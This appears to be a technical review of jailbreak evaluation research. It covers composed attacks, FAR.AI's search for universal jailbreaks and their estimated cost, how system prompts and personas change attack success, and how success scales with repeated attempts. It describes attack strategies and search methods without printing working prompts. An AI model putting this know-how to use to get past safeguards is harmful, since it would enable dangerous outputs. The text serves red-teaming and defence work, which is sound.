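The failures had at least two causes. In some pairs, the techniques interfered with each other before the prompt reached the target model. Transformations that scramble or encode the text, when applied first, often left the second rewriter with nothing it could work on, and some pairs produced no complete prompts at all. Other pairs produced complete prompts that still failed. One family kept both transformations in an average of 338 of the 520 prompts but succeeded on only 0.76% of them. Only the second kind of failure is evidence about the target model's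 safeguards. An attacker who writes prompts by hand, or checks them before sending, can avoid most failures of the first kind.

### How far to trust the 5% to 14%

The filter removed about half of the 132 pairs before the validity check. Among the pairs that Bugnot and colleagues compared, the share that succeeded was 10% to 28%, roughly twice the share among all 132. The dropped pairs may also contain synergy on the minority of goals where both transformations survived, but an attacker gets little from a pair that rarely produces a usable prompt.

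The validity check also compares rates over different goals. The pair's ASR covers only the goals with complete prompts, while the single techniques' rates cover all 520. Suppose a technique succeeds on 20% of all goals but on 30% of the 134 for which a pair has complete prompts, because those requests are easier to rewrite. If the pair scores 25% on those 134, it counts as an improvement even though the single technique does better on the same goals. Bugnot and colleagues warn that selection can distort the pairs' success rates, but their filter removes only the smallest samples. To remove the bias, they would have to score the single techniques on the same goals as the pair.

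The rule also leaves no margin for noise, since it counts any improvement over the better component, however small. If a pair's true ASR is 10%, the standard error of the measured rate over 134 prompts is about 2.6 points. A pair exactly as good as its better component will pass close to half the time, so 14 to 36 such pairs would be enough to produce all 7 to 18 successes on a model by luck. Some of the gains were substantial, so luck is unlikely to explain them all. But no pair helped on all three models, which we would expect from noise as well as from real differences between the models.

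The better-component test is also lenient. Two techniques tried separately succeed on at least as many goals as the better one alone, so an attacker with two attempts would find even fewer of these pairs worth using. Bugnot and colleagues report no ASR for the plain goals, so a log-odds test can't be run on their figures.

Two features of the design limit what the results show about the threat from combined attacks. The chaining was naive. The order was fixed, no pair had more than two transformations, and nobody adjusted a prompt that came out badly. Bugnot and colleagues chose this to isolate the interactions, and regard the result as a lower bound on the threat. The models were also old by the time the paper appeared in May 2026. The researchers wanted targets on which weak attacks would sometimes work, which makes sense for measuring interactions, but their percentages are weak evidence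 about current models with filters and monitors around them.

### FAR.AI's search through composed attacks

Timm and colleagues built FAR.AI's leaderboard to learn how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak, and searched a very large set of combinations for one. They collected 67 building blocks, which they call primitives, mostly by adapting ideas from papers, code repositories and online forums.

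- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request and can work as attacks by themselves.
- 21 augmentations add something that supports the request.
- 17 transforms change the form of the content, for instance its language or encoding.
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages for use after the model's first answer.

A variant combines one core strategy with any number of augmentations, at most one transform and an optional follow-up, all with fixed wording. Timm and colleagues limited the transforms to one because chains of them tend to produce text the model cannot read, much as Bugnot and colleagues found. Even so, there are more than 10⁸ valid variants, all of them static attacks.

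Nobody can run 10⁸ variants, so the team took two samples. The random pool contained 1,000 variants, split evenly among the core strategies and otherwise chosen at random rather than with a covering array. For the expert pool, one experienced red-teamer specified 500 variants by hand, also split evenly among the core strategies. The red-teamer chose everything else freely but did not tune the variants to any particular model or domain.

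The 360 goals are divided equally among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are requests for technical information with little legitimate use, and the other half include an openly harmful purpose. Running 1,500 variants on all 360 goals and four models would take 2.16 million trials, so the team used a three-stage funnel instead and judged each combination of variant, model and domain separately.

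1. Each variant faces 8 goals per domain and has to succeed on at least 4.
2. Survivors face 24 new goals in that domain and have to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining variants face all 72 goals in the domain, and those that succeed on at least 75% count as universal jailbreaks.

The first stage takes 240,000 trials, about a ninth of the full design. It discards few good attacks, since a variant with a true ASR of 75% has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least 4 of 8 goals. A variant with a true ASR of 20% has a 6% chance of passing, and the second stage will almost certainly eliminate it. The 72 final goals appear to include the 32 used for screening, which would slightly inflate the measured ASR of the variants that pass.

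| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The raw counts understate how much the expert helped, because the expert pool was half the size. For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of random variants and 77% of expert variants were universal in at least one domain, a twelvefold difference. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%, about a 26-fold difference. Most of the universal jailbreaks from random search were universal in only one domain, while many more of the expert's were universal in three or more.

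Grok 4.5 was not consistently safer than the older Grok 4.3. Ten expert variants were universal in biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 had similar or higher numbers of universal expert variants in the other four domains, and random search found more universal jailbreaks on it overall.

Timm and colleagues screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with zeros, at a medium reasoning setting and the other two at a high one. They expect more reasoning to make a model harder to jailbreak, so the difference in settings does not explain the zeros.

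The automated judge probably made the counts too low. When the team compared it with human labels on 600 responses, it had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those error rates were the same for every attack, a variant would need a true ASR of about 98% to reach a measured 75%. The rates must vary between attacks, since 385 of the expert's 500 variants reached 75% on Grok 4.5. Still, some variants that measured just under 75% on the two weaker models were probably universal.

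### Random search as a guide to expert search

Timm and colleagues compared the two pools' average ASR in each domain for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ten pairs of averages had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean that both pools ranked the ten combinations of model and domain identically. The team concludes that the expert exploited the same weak points that random search had exposed and did not discover new kinds.

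If this holds more widely, testers with little money could run a random search and send experts to the domains where it succeeds most often. The evidence is thin, though. With ten points, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.72 to 0.98, and that assumes the points are independent, though they come from only two models. Both pools also drew on the same 67 primitives and faced the same goals and judge, which makes some agreement likely. And because the correlation is between domain averages, it shows that the random variants and the expert's tended to work in the same domains, but not that they worked on the same goals or for the same reasons.

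Because random search varied the primitives independently, the team could estimate each one's effect by subtracting the success rate of variants without it from the rate of variants with it. The five primitives that the expert favoured most, relative to random search, all raised the success rate. Five others that appeared only in the random pool had almost no effect or lowered it. Much of the expert's advantage may therefore have come from leaving out ineffective or counterproductive primitives.

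These results do not measure synergy. Timm and colleagues recommend testing composed attacks because jailbreaks often become more effective when techniques are combined, but they do not compare their universal jailbreaks with the same core strategies used alone. Some of the 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 may succeed because of one strong primitive, with the others adding nothing. An analyst could partly test for synergy by searching the random pool for pairs of primitives that do better together than their separate effects predict, but the paper reports effects only for individual primitives.

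### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

The number of universal jailbreaks found depends on how many variants the tester tried, so FAR.AI also reports the cost per jailbreak. The simpler of its two calculations divides the total spent on a model by that number. This gives the headline figures of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and implies that the random search cost about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

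A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, and ten near-copies of the same attack are harder to find by chance than ten different ones. The other calculation accounts for both points by assuming an attacker who takes candidates in random order and tests each on 8 goals. If a candidate succeeds on at least half, she extends the test to 103 goals, and she stops at the first candidate that reaches 75%. Timm and colleagues chose 103 because it is the smallest sample that can distinguish a true attack success rate of 85% from one of 75% with a 5% risk of a false acceptance and an 80% chance of detecting the better attack.

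1. The price of an attempt, c, is the average cost of one response at the provider's published rates.
2. The number of attempts per candidate is 8 + s × (103 − 8), where s is the average chance of passing the 8-goal screen.
3. The number of candidates tried before a success is the size of the pool divided by the sum of the candidates' weights. A candidate's weight is its chance of passing the screen multiplied by its chance of passing the longer test, so the sum is the number of successes the pool should yield. For the longer test, the team first adjusts each candidate's ASR. It counts 50% or less as zero and 90% or more as 100%, and rescales the rates in between, which lowers those below about 77% and raises those above.
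4. A redundancy factor of 1 or more raises the cost when the successful candidates share most of their primitives.

The estimated cost is the product of the cost per response, the average number of attempts per candidate, the number of candidates tried and the redundancy factor. Suppose a pool has 1,000 candidates, a response costs 2 cents, a tenth of the candidates pass the screen, the weights sum to 20 and the redundancy factor is 1.5. Each candidate then takes 17.5 attempts on average, which cost 35 cents. The attacker works through 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 candidates, which the redundancy factor raises to 75, and spends about $26.

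Outside biology, where random search found nothing on any model, this method puts the cost at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skips the screen and gives every candidate the full test would pay $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5. The two calculations can give quite different prices for the same domain. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24, which is apparently the simple average, while the figure for the sequential attacker is $206.

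When no candidate succeeds, the weights sum to almost zero and the estimated cost has no upper limit. Timm and colleagues then replace the sum with 3.0, the largest expected number of successes compatible, at 95% confidence, with finding none. In the invented pool, the attacker would need to try at least 1,000 ÷ 3 ≈ 333 candidates on average. If nearly all of them failed the screen, each would take 8 attempts, and the total cost would be at least about $53.

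The published bound for the real models is $14,200, which is probably too high for the attacker it describes. The bound is the same for all twelve combinations of model and domain without a universal jailbreak, even though the providers charge different prices, and it is the same whether or not the attacker uses the screen. But screening cut the estimates for Grok 4.5 by a factor of 4.6 to 7. It should reduce the cost even more where almost every candidate fails, because each failure takes 8 attempts with screening instead of 103. By that reasoning, the bound would be nearer $1,100.

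The entry for Grok 4.5 in biology raises the same doubt. If the whole random search on that model cost about $3,700 for five domains, finding nothing in one of them can't show that an attacker would need to spend $14,200. Timm and colleagues do not state the inputs to the bound, so outsiders cannot settle the question. A lower figure would probably leave the ranking of the four models unchanged, but the launch post's claim that prices differ by more than a hundredfold might no longer hold, since $1,100 is only about 19 times $58.

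Even a correct bound would apply only to the average cost of a search, so some attackers would spend less. If the true success rate were exactly at the bound, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak for a tenth of that cost. The bound also applies only to random search with FAR.AI's kit. As *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges, the prices assume an attacker who already has the team's tools, and they measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for one. An attacker who revises her prompts after refusals might spend far less, or succeed where no static variant would.

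The four models tested in July 2026 are also no longer the newest. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, has November 2026 results for newer models. A single attempt got past the safeguards on chemical weapons 5.7% of the time for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates don't show whether FAR.AI's kit would still find a universal jailbreak, because they come from different attacks and goals, and a few attacks could work nearly every time even if the average success rate is low.

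### Why both results can be true

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bugnot and colleagues estimated how often a pair of techniques works better than either one alone, and found that it seldom does. Timm and colleagues searched a large sample for the best attacks, and an attacker needs only one that works. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of random variants were universal in at least one domain, so an attacker trying variants at random would need only about 56 attempts on average to find one. On Grok 4.5, the average would be about 16.

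The percentages in the two studies measure different things. Bugnot and colleagues count a pair that raises the ASR from 2% to 4% as a success, although it would be worthless to most attackers. Timm and colleagues count a variant that succeeds on 80% of goals as a universal jailbreak, even if its core strategy alone would have succeeded on 85%. The studies also differ in their models, goals, judges and number of components, so neither can confirm or refute the other.

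A tester who samples too few combinations may wrongly conclude that combining techniques makes no difference. If she had tried ten random variants on Gemini 3.1 Pro, she would have had an 83% chance of finding no universal jailbreak. With 100 variants, that chance would have fallen to 16%.

A search can also test for synergy with little extra work. Once it has found a strong variant, the tester removes one component at a time and reruns the rest on the same goals with the same number of attempts. If the ASR stays about the same without a component, that component was not needed. If the ASR drops sharply whichever component the tester removes, the attack depends on the combination, and a benchmark that runs each technique separately would have missed it.

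## Changing the system prompt

Bugnot and colleagues combined techniques inside the attacker's message and left the rest of the model's input unchanged. In a real product, the rest usually includes a system prompt. Companies that build on a model use it to set the assistant's name, tone, tools and output format, because rewriting instructions is much cheaper than retraining the model.

Real system prompts are long and mostly practical. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) analysed 407 of them from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed by users. The prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. A simple classifier assigned about 58% of the words in the whole collection to tools and procedures and about 5% to safety policy. These shares are rough, because the classifier sorted only 35 of 48 test passages correctly.

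Even the default system prompt varies between papers. In *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025), the standard prompt for Llama-2 includes instructions to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while the one for Vicuna only describes a helpful assistant. Two papers can both report a default ASR for Llama-2 but have used different system prompts. Testers should publish the exact text of their default prompt, or state that it was empty.

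### Choosing the prompts

A school with one chatbot can test its own system prompt. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) recommends testing the finished application, because public benchmarks often don't fit real deployments. Choosing which prompts to test is harder for a developer whose model runs under thousands of prompts that other companies wrote.

To estimate average risk, the developer needs a sample of real deployments. *AISPA* (2026) covers 88 system prompts from commercial products, including 37 from general chatbots and 25 from coding assistants but only 9 from autonomous agents. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) has 1,309, of which 1,107 come from one community collection of single-purpose assistants. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) gathered 1,850 from OpenAI's GPT Store and a similar platform, HuggingChat. None of these is a random sample of what people use.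 If a tester knows each product type's share of harmful requests, she can partly correct for this by sampling prompts separately from each type and weighting the results by those shares.

Published prompts can also differ from the ones a product uses. Patsakis and colleagues compared five prompts that Anthropic had published with leaked versions for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words, about a third of them on safety, while the leaked ones averaged 20,215 words, about 9% on safety. Nobody outside the company can confirm the leaks' accuracy, but they suggest that a test using only published prompts would contain a higher proportion of safety text than the product does and omit most of the tool instructions.

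A structured set is better for learning which properties of a prompt matter. The tester writes prompts of similar length that differ in a planned way, for example in role or tone. She should write several versions of each, since wording can matter as much as content. In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026), changing one sentence of a system prompt lowered harmful compliance by about 47 percentage points on one model.

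A company deciding what to write in its own prompt needs a third kind of set, in which the safety instructions get stronger step by step. It might start with no safety text, add a general reminder, then state which requests to refuse, and finally say what to do in doubtful cases. This shows how much protection each addition provides. The company also has to send harmless requests, because a prompt that makes the model refuse everything would get a perfect ASR of zero.

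### One attack under several prompts

Park and colleagues tested five short personality descriptions as system prompts, one for each trait in psychology's Big Five model, alongside the default prompt. None of the five descriptions mentions safety. The targets were seven open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Vicuna families.

Park and colleagues used three existing attacks. In one, a second language model rewrites the request until it works. Another uses the probabilities the target assigns to possible words. The third needs full access to the target and improves its prompts with a genetic algorithm. They built each attack in the default condition for 50 goals, then sent the same text to the model under all six system prompts. GPT-4 judged the responses and agreed with human experts on 92 of 100 test cases.

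The prompts made a very large difference in four of the 21 combinations of model and attack.

| Model | Attack | ASR in the default | ASR under the five personality prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Word probabilities | 2% | 10% to 58% |
| Llama-2-13B | Word probabilities | 14% | 6% to 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Word probabilities | 90% | 38% to 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genetic algorithm | 54% | 2% to 58% |

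In the other 17 combinations, no prompt changed the ASR by more than 16 points. Seven of the 21 combinations started above 80%, which left little room for an increase.

Without an attack, harmful requests succeeded 0% of the time under every system prompt. On Llama-2-7B, the personality prompt alone succeeded on 0% of goals, the attack alone on 2%, and the two together on 58%. Adding the separate effects predicts 2%, so the interaction is 56 percentage points. A tester who varied the system prompt but sent only requests without an attack would have concluded that the prompt made no difference.

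No personality was consistently safe or unsafe. The prompt that produced the 58% made no difference on the same model under the genetic algorithm. Under the attack that uses a second language model, the paper's text reports a rise of 4 points, but its results table shows a fall of 2 points.

### How much of this could be chance

Park and colleagues report that in 18 of the 21 combinations, at least one of the five personality prompts had a higher ASR than the default. That count is close to what chance would produce, so it isn't strong evidence against the default. If all six prompts were interchangeable, the default would have the highest ASR one time in six, and another prompt would beat it in about 17.5 of the 21 combinations. Allowing for ties in the data lowers the expected number to about 16.

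The personality prompts barely changed the average attack success rate (ASR) because the rises and falls nearly cancel. Across all 21 combinations, the published rates average 37.8% in the default setting and 38.2% under the personality prompts.

With 50 goals, each goal is worth two percentage points, so a shift of 10 points is only five goals and could easily be noise. But chance does not plausibly explain the rise from 2% to 58% (1 goal to 29) or the fall from 54% to 2% (27 goals to 1).

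In a larger test on all 520 goals in AdvBench, the list from which the 50 came, the same prompt again raised the ASR, from 1.5% to 53.9%. But on two other goal sets, the same attack's ASR on Llama-2-7B stayed at 0% under all six prompts, so a large effect on one list of goals may be absent on another. The fall on Llama-3.1-8B under the word-probability attack also occurred on both of these sets, from 97% to 69% and from 90% to 60%.

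The gaps between system prompts also depend on the sampling temperature. Park and colleagues set it to zero, as JailbreakBench does. When they raised it to 1 on Llama-2-7B, the default ASR under the word-probability attack rose from 2% to 20% and the gaps between prompts narrowed. Under the genetic algorithm, the gaps widened. The 56-point gap was measured at temperature zero, where the word-probability attack's results were most spread out, and products often run at higher temperatures.

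### Role prompts that people share

Personality descriptions are an artificial choice, so Park and colleagues also tested role prompts, which ask the model to act as, for example, a tutor, an editor or a software engineer. They drew 15 at random from 51 suitable ones in a public collection. On Llama-2-13B, where the default ASR was 14%, the role prompts changed the ASR by between −10 and +50 points. On Llama-2-7B, all 15 raised it from 2% to between 10% and 86%, averaging about 52%.

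The default prompt may be unusual, since every alternative beats it by so much. If the default contained Llama-2's standard safety text, replacing it with a role prompt would have removed a safeguard as well as added a role. The paper's description of the default doesn't make clear whether it contained that text.

The riskiest roles also differed between the two models. The rank correlation between their results is close to zero, and the prompt with the highest ASR on the larger model came twelfth of 15 on the smaller one. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found much higher correlations, from 0.71 to 0.96, between models in how dangerous they became under different personas. The two studies used different personas and models, so risk rankings may carry over between models only for some kinds of prompt. Until that is clearer, a tester should not assume that a prompt safe on one model is safe on another.

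Rewording the personality prompts gave a more regular result. Park and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each prompt and ran them on Llama-2-13B under the word-probability attack. The paraphrases' average ASRs ranked the personalities in the same order as the originals did, so the prompts' meaning clearly mattered. However, each of the five averages was 6 to 17 points higher than the ASR of the corresponding original. One original had an ASR of 6%, well below the default's 14%, so testing it alone would have suggested that the personality was protective, but its paraphrases averaged 18%.

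### A direction linked to refusal

Park and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's internal computations. At each layer, a language model represents its input as long lists of numbers called activations. Andy Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that refusal depends on a single direction among these numbers, roughly a weighted sum of them. A system prompt might shift the activations along such a direction, letting an attack succeed that would narrowly fail in the default condition.

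To test this, they recorded Llama-2-13B's activations just before it began each answer, for 50 goals under six prompts. They fitted a logistic regression to the 300 results to separate successful attacks from failed ones. The regression scored a random success above a random failure about 97% of the time. Its average score under each prompt had a correlation of 0.94 with that prompt's ASR.

Both figures probably overstate the support for the explanation. Each goal appears six times in the data, and ordinary cross-validation, which trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, can put copies of one goal in both parts. The regression may therefore be partly learning which goals are easy. Also, a score that separates successes from failures will be higher, on average, for prompts with more successes.

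A harder test used the regression from the personality prompts to predict results under the role prompts. The regression ranked successes above failures 89% of the time, and its correlation with ASR fell to 0.61, which accounts for about 37% of the variation between prompts. This is useful evidence of a shared pattern, but as Park and colleagues acknowledge, it does not establish a cause. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) comes closer to establishing one, because it altered persona-related activations directly and found that refusal changed.

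### Replaying an attack or rebuilding it

Park and colleagues' main results come from replayed attacks, which they built under the default system prompt and reused unchanged under the others. Replay estimates the risk from someone who copies an attack that worked elsewhere. It also isolates the effect of the system prompt, since nothing else differs between the runs. Rebuilding the attack under each prompt estimates what an attacker could do by working on the product itself. This requires a new search for each prompt, and a difference in ASR then reflects both the model's refusals and how well the search worked under the new prompt.

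When an attack tuned to the default system prompt is replayed under a different one, a rise in its success rate is stronger evidence of a change in robustness than a fall. The attack should be less effective under the new prompt, so the rise to 58% occurred despite that disadvantage. The fall from 54% to 2% is harder to interpret. The new prompt may have strengthened the model's refusals, or the attack may have been too specific to the default prompt, in which case an attacker could rebuild it and recover much of the 54% success rate.

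Park and colleagues rebuilt only the word-probability attack. The ASRs changed by at most 4 points on six of the models and by up to 12 on Llama-2-7B, where the largest change was a decrease. But for about 80% of the goals they compared, the search produced exactly the same attack text as before, so the experiment provides little evidence about an attacker who designs an attack around a particular system prompt.

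Replaying attacks may weaken them less than expected. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) reused attacks across models and, in a test of one multi-turn attack, found no notable gap in success rate between the models they were made for and the others. Still, a replayed attack is static, so its ASR is only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could reach. A sensible compromise is to replay attacks under every prompt and rebuild them for a few, with the same attempt budget for each. The results should report the replayed and rebuilt rates separately.

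### Newer models and safety prompts

The models in Park and colleagues' study date from 2023 and 2024. A larger test on a somewhat newer model found a similar spread. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested Gemma 3 4B on the same 2,622 prompts under each of 100 system prompts. The ASR ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. With that many test prompts, sampling error is only about one percentage point. However, some of the system prompts contained safety guidelines, so the range does not describe ordinary roles alone.

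The judge is a bigger problem because it counted any answer of at least ten characters as a success unless the answer contained one of 30 refusal phrases. If a system prompt kept the model on the subject of cooking, an irrelevant answer could count as a jailbreak. When Park and colleagues checked a similar keyword judge against human labels, it marked 53% of the failed jailbreaks as successes.

Helm and colleagues also offer a way to screen many system prompts without fully testing each one. They send a few test prompts under a new system prompt, compare the answers with those from system prompts they have already tested, and predict its ASR from the most similar ones. Combining this prediction with the results of the test prompts themselves identified the most vulnerable quarter of system prompts with an average precision of 0.86 from 50 test prompts, compared with about 0.25 for guessing.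 A developer could use this method to decide which of its customers' system prompts need a full test.

For current frontier models the evidence is thinner. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, under 72 prompts with different priorities and levels of detail. They sent requests without jailbreak attacks and asked whether a prompt helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones or just makes it refuse more of both. If H is the share of unsafe requests refused and F the share of safe ones refused, the two measures are:

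discriminability = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A lower criterion means more refusals of both safe and unsafe requests. The average criterion was 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusal and 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering, and it was lower with the refusal prompts on all 13 models. Discriminability changed much less. If it stays at its average of about 2.37, this change in criterion raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. More explicit instructions had the same kind of effect. The three proprietary models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so their individual results are very uncertain.

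Some system prompts make models answer more harmful requests and also refuse more harmless ones. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), assigning a persona initially had both effects. A tester who measured only ASR would have missed the additional refusals.

Safety prompts reduce successful attacks. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a safety-monitor persona raised refusals on JailbreakBench from 53.2% to 70.9%. xAI (2025) reported in its Grok 4 model card that a warning about jailbreaks in the system prompt greatly reduced the ASR. In *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026), a short safety instruction cut the average ASR for agents with tools from 55.2% to 19.5%. However, fine-tuning may change how well such instructions work.

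An API customer can remove such text or write an attack into the system prompt. The model card for Grok 4.20 (xAI, 2026) therefore reports separate violation rates for jailbreaks by the user (at most 2%) and jailbreaks through the system prompt (rounded to zero). These rates cover only the attacks xAI chose, so they don't measure how the model would respond to the worst system prompt a customer could write.

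Recent models also differ in how much ordinary context affects them. *CyberDualEval* (2026) added realistic background to the user's message, not the system prompt, in 50 cybersecurity tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash barely changed, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of correct refusals fell from 54.5% to 20.8%. No comparable study has yet tested models of this generation against fixed and rebuilt attacks under a broad sample of real system prompts. The large shifts in older models are therefore a reason to test newer ones, but they can't be used to estimate how newer models will behave.

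## Longer conversations and repeated attempts

A company can set its system prompt, but it has less control over how long a user keeps trying. After a refusal, the user can reply in the same conversation, which adds a turn (one user message and the model's answer), and the model sees everything that came before. The user can also ask again in a new conversation, which adds a try, and the model usually has no record of the earlier ones. Testers often mix the two, because a ten-turn conversation also gives the attacker ten responses.

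### The same score from two different models

Suppose each try at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All K tries then fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so:

chance of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each try has a 1% chance of success on every goal, one try per goal gives an ASR of 1% and 90 tries give about 60%. But a single-try ASR of 1% could also come from a model that always gives harmful help with one goal in 100 and never with the other 99. For that model, the ASR stays at 1% after 90 tries per goal, because the extra tries never succeed on a new goal.

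The formula holds for one goal at a time, so the tester has to apply it to each goal and average the results. Applying it to the average p instead gives the highest ASR possible for that number of tries, because any variation in p between goals lowers the true ASR. A single-try ASR of 1% is compatible with anything from 1% to 60% at 90 tries.

The two models also need different remedies. Limiting attempts per user would protect the first model but not the second, whose developer should find and fix the one weak goal.

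To tell them apart, the tester can draw several responses for each goal. With 20 responses to each of 100 goals, both models give about 20 harmful responses out of 2,000. The first model's harmful responses are spread over about 18 goals, while the second model's all belong to one. Rerunning only the goals on which the first try succeeded needs fewer responses. The reruns will succeed every time on the second model and almost never on the first, but they give no information about the goals that failed.

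Real defences can differ in the same way. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 goals. One defence stopped 99.8% of attempts but failed at least once on 12 goals, while another stopped 95.6% and failed on 10. The second defence let through about 440 harmful responses, against about 20 for the first, but they all came from those 10 goals. If every goal had had the same 4.4% success rate per attempt, the second defence would have failed on about 99 goals.

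### Measuring success at a given budget

One response per prompt is a poor basis for any of these figures. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, drew ten responses to each of 10,329 attack prompts and reported the mean and maximum judge scores separately. The mean measures how dependable an attack is, but the maximum matters more to an attacker who can keep trying, because it measures how far the best attempt got.

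A tester who has stored M responses for each goal can calculate the ASR at any budget K up to M without running anything more. If k of the M responses to a goal succeeded, the chance that a random set of K includes at least one success is:

1 − C(M − k, K) ÷ C(M, K)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of ten responses succeeds, the estimated probability of success with a budget of five attempts is 1 − 126 ÷ 252, or 50%. The ASR averages this probability over all goals. This method uses every stored response, so it is less noisy than counting successes among the first five.

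The calculation describes an attacker's chances only if the responses come from different attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that part of its own pipeline had sent one fixed prompt 100 times at temperature zero, which amounted to a single attempt. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each goal by the number of tries. After the pipeline was fixed, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low ratio doesn't always indicate a fault, since a filter that blocks every try returns the same refusal each time. But a benchmark that fixes the temperature at zero, as JailbreakBench does, can't measure repeated attempts unless the prompts vary.

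Even 100 failed tries do not show that a goal is safe. If the true success rate is 0.1%, 100 tries have a 90% chance of all failing, but an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. More tries also produce more false positives from the judge.

### Extrapolating to larger budgets

An attacker with a script can make thousands of attempts at one goal, but a tester with hundreds of goals usually can't make that many at each. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to predict the ASR over many attempts from tests with only a few.

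*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) fitted the curve −log(ASR) = aK⁻ᵇ to results from several models and used it to forecast success from a tenth as many samples. The fit was good, but the exponent b was less reliable because, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) notes, sampling for each goal stopped at the first success or after 10,000 tries. A goal's success rate is hard to estimate from one success, since a success on the first try could come from luck or from an easy goal. A tester who plans to extrapolate should make a set number of tries at every goal and continue after a success.

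Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the uneven difficulty of goals directly. They assume that the goals' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from the number of successes on each goal. One of its two parameters, α, is small when many goals have success rates near zero. Their most accurate method starts from the ASR measured at n tries and predicts the ASR at a larger budget K:

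ASR(K) = 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n ÷ K)^α

Suppose the ASR is 60% at 100 tries and α is 0.4. The attack has not yet succeeded on 40% of goals. Increasing the number of tries to 1,000 multiplies that share by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4, which leaves 16% and gives a predicted ASR of 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 goals with three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 tries per goal, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. The simple formula, using each goal's observed success rate as p, was off by 12.04 points because it gives a goal with no successes in 100 tries a zero chance of ever succeeding. In five of the 12 combinations, the true ASR was above 98%, which makes prediction easier. On the other seven, the mean error was about 2.3 points for the new method and 17.2 for the simple formula, so the new method's advantage isn't limited to the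 easy cases.

The same experiments show why a ranking of attacks needs to state how many tries were allowed. On GPT-4.1 mini, one attack had a lower ASR than another at a single try but a higher ASR by 15 tries.

The prediction depends heavily on the hardest goals, and 100 tries provide the least information about those. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent α is constant. Working with five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, Biroli fitted a distribution with fewer extremely hard goals and used results from up to 100 tries to predict results at 10,000. Under this distribution, the exponent rises with the number of tries, so a forecast with a fixed exponent would underestimate the ASR for a very persistent attacker.

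Other researchers had reported that attack success rises faster at very large budgets. Biroli argues that a finite list of goals could produce this effect by itself. Once the attack has succeeded on all but the hardest goal, the chance that it still hasn't succeeded on that one falls exponentially with the number of further tries. The curve then reflects one or two goals and is weak evidence about harmful requests in general.

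Biroli also treats the number of different prompts and the number of responses to each prompt as separate budgets. A prompt that has failed ten times is probably weak, so sampling ten more responses to it is usually less useful than trying ten new prompts. Two tests with 100 responses per goal can therefore give different ASRs if one used 100 prompts and the other used ten.

A developer may instead want to know whether any of the next 90,000 requests will draw a harmful output. This depends on the requests most likely to do so, at the opposite end of the distribution from the hardest goals. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured the probability that each request would draw a particular harmful output. They took the ten highest probabilities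 in a small sample, applied a logarithmic transformation, and extended a straight line through them to forecast the highest probability in a larger set. With a sample of 900 requests, 86% of their forecasts for 90,000 requests were within a factor of ten of the true value.

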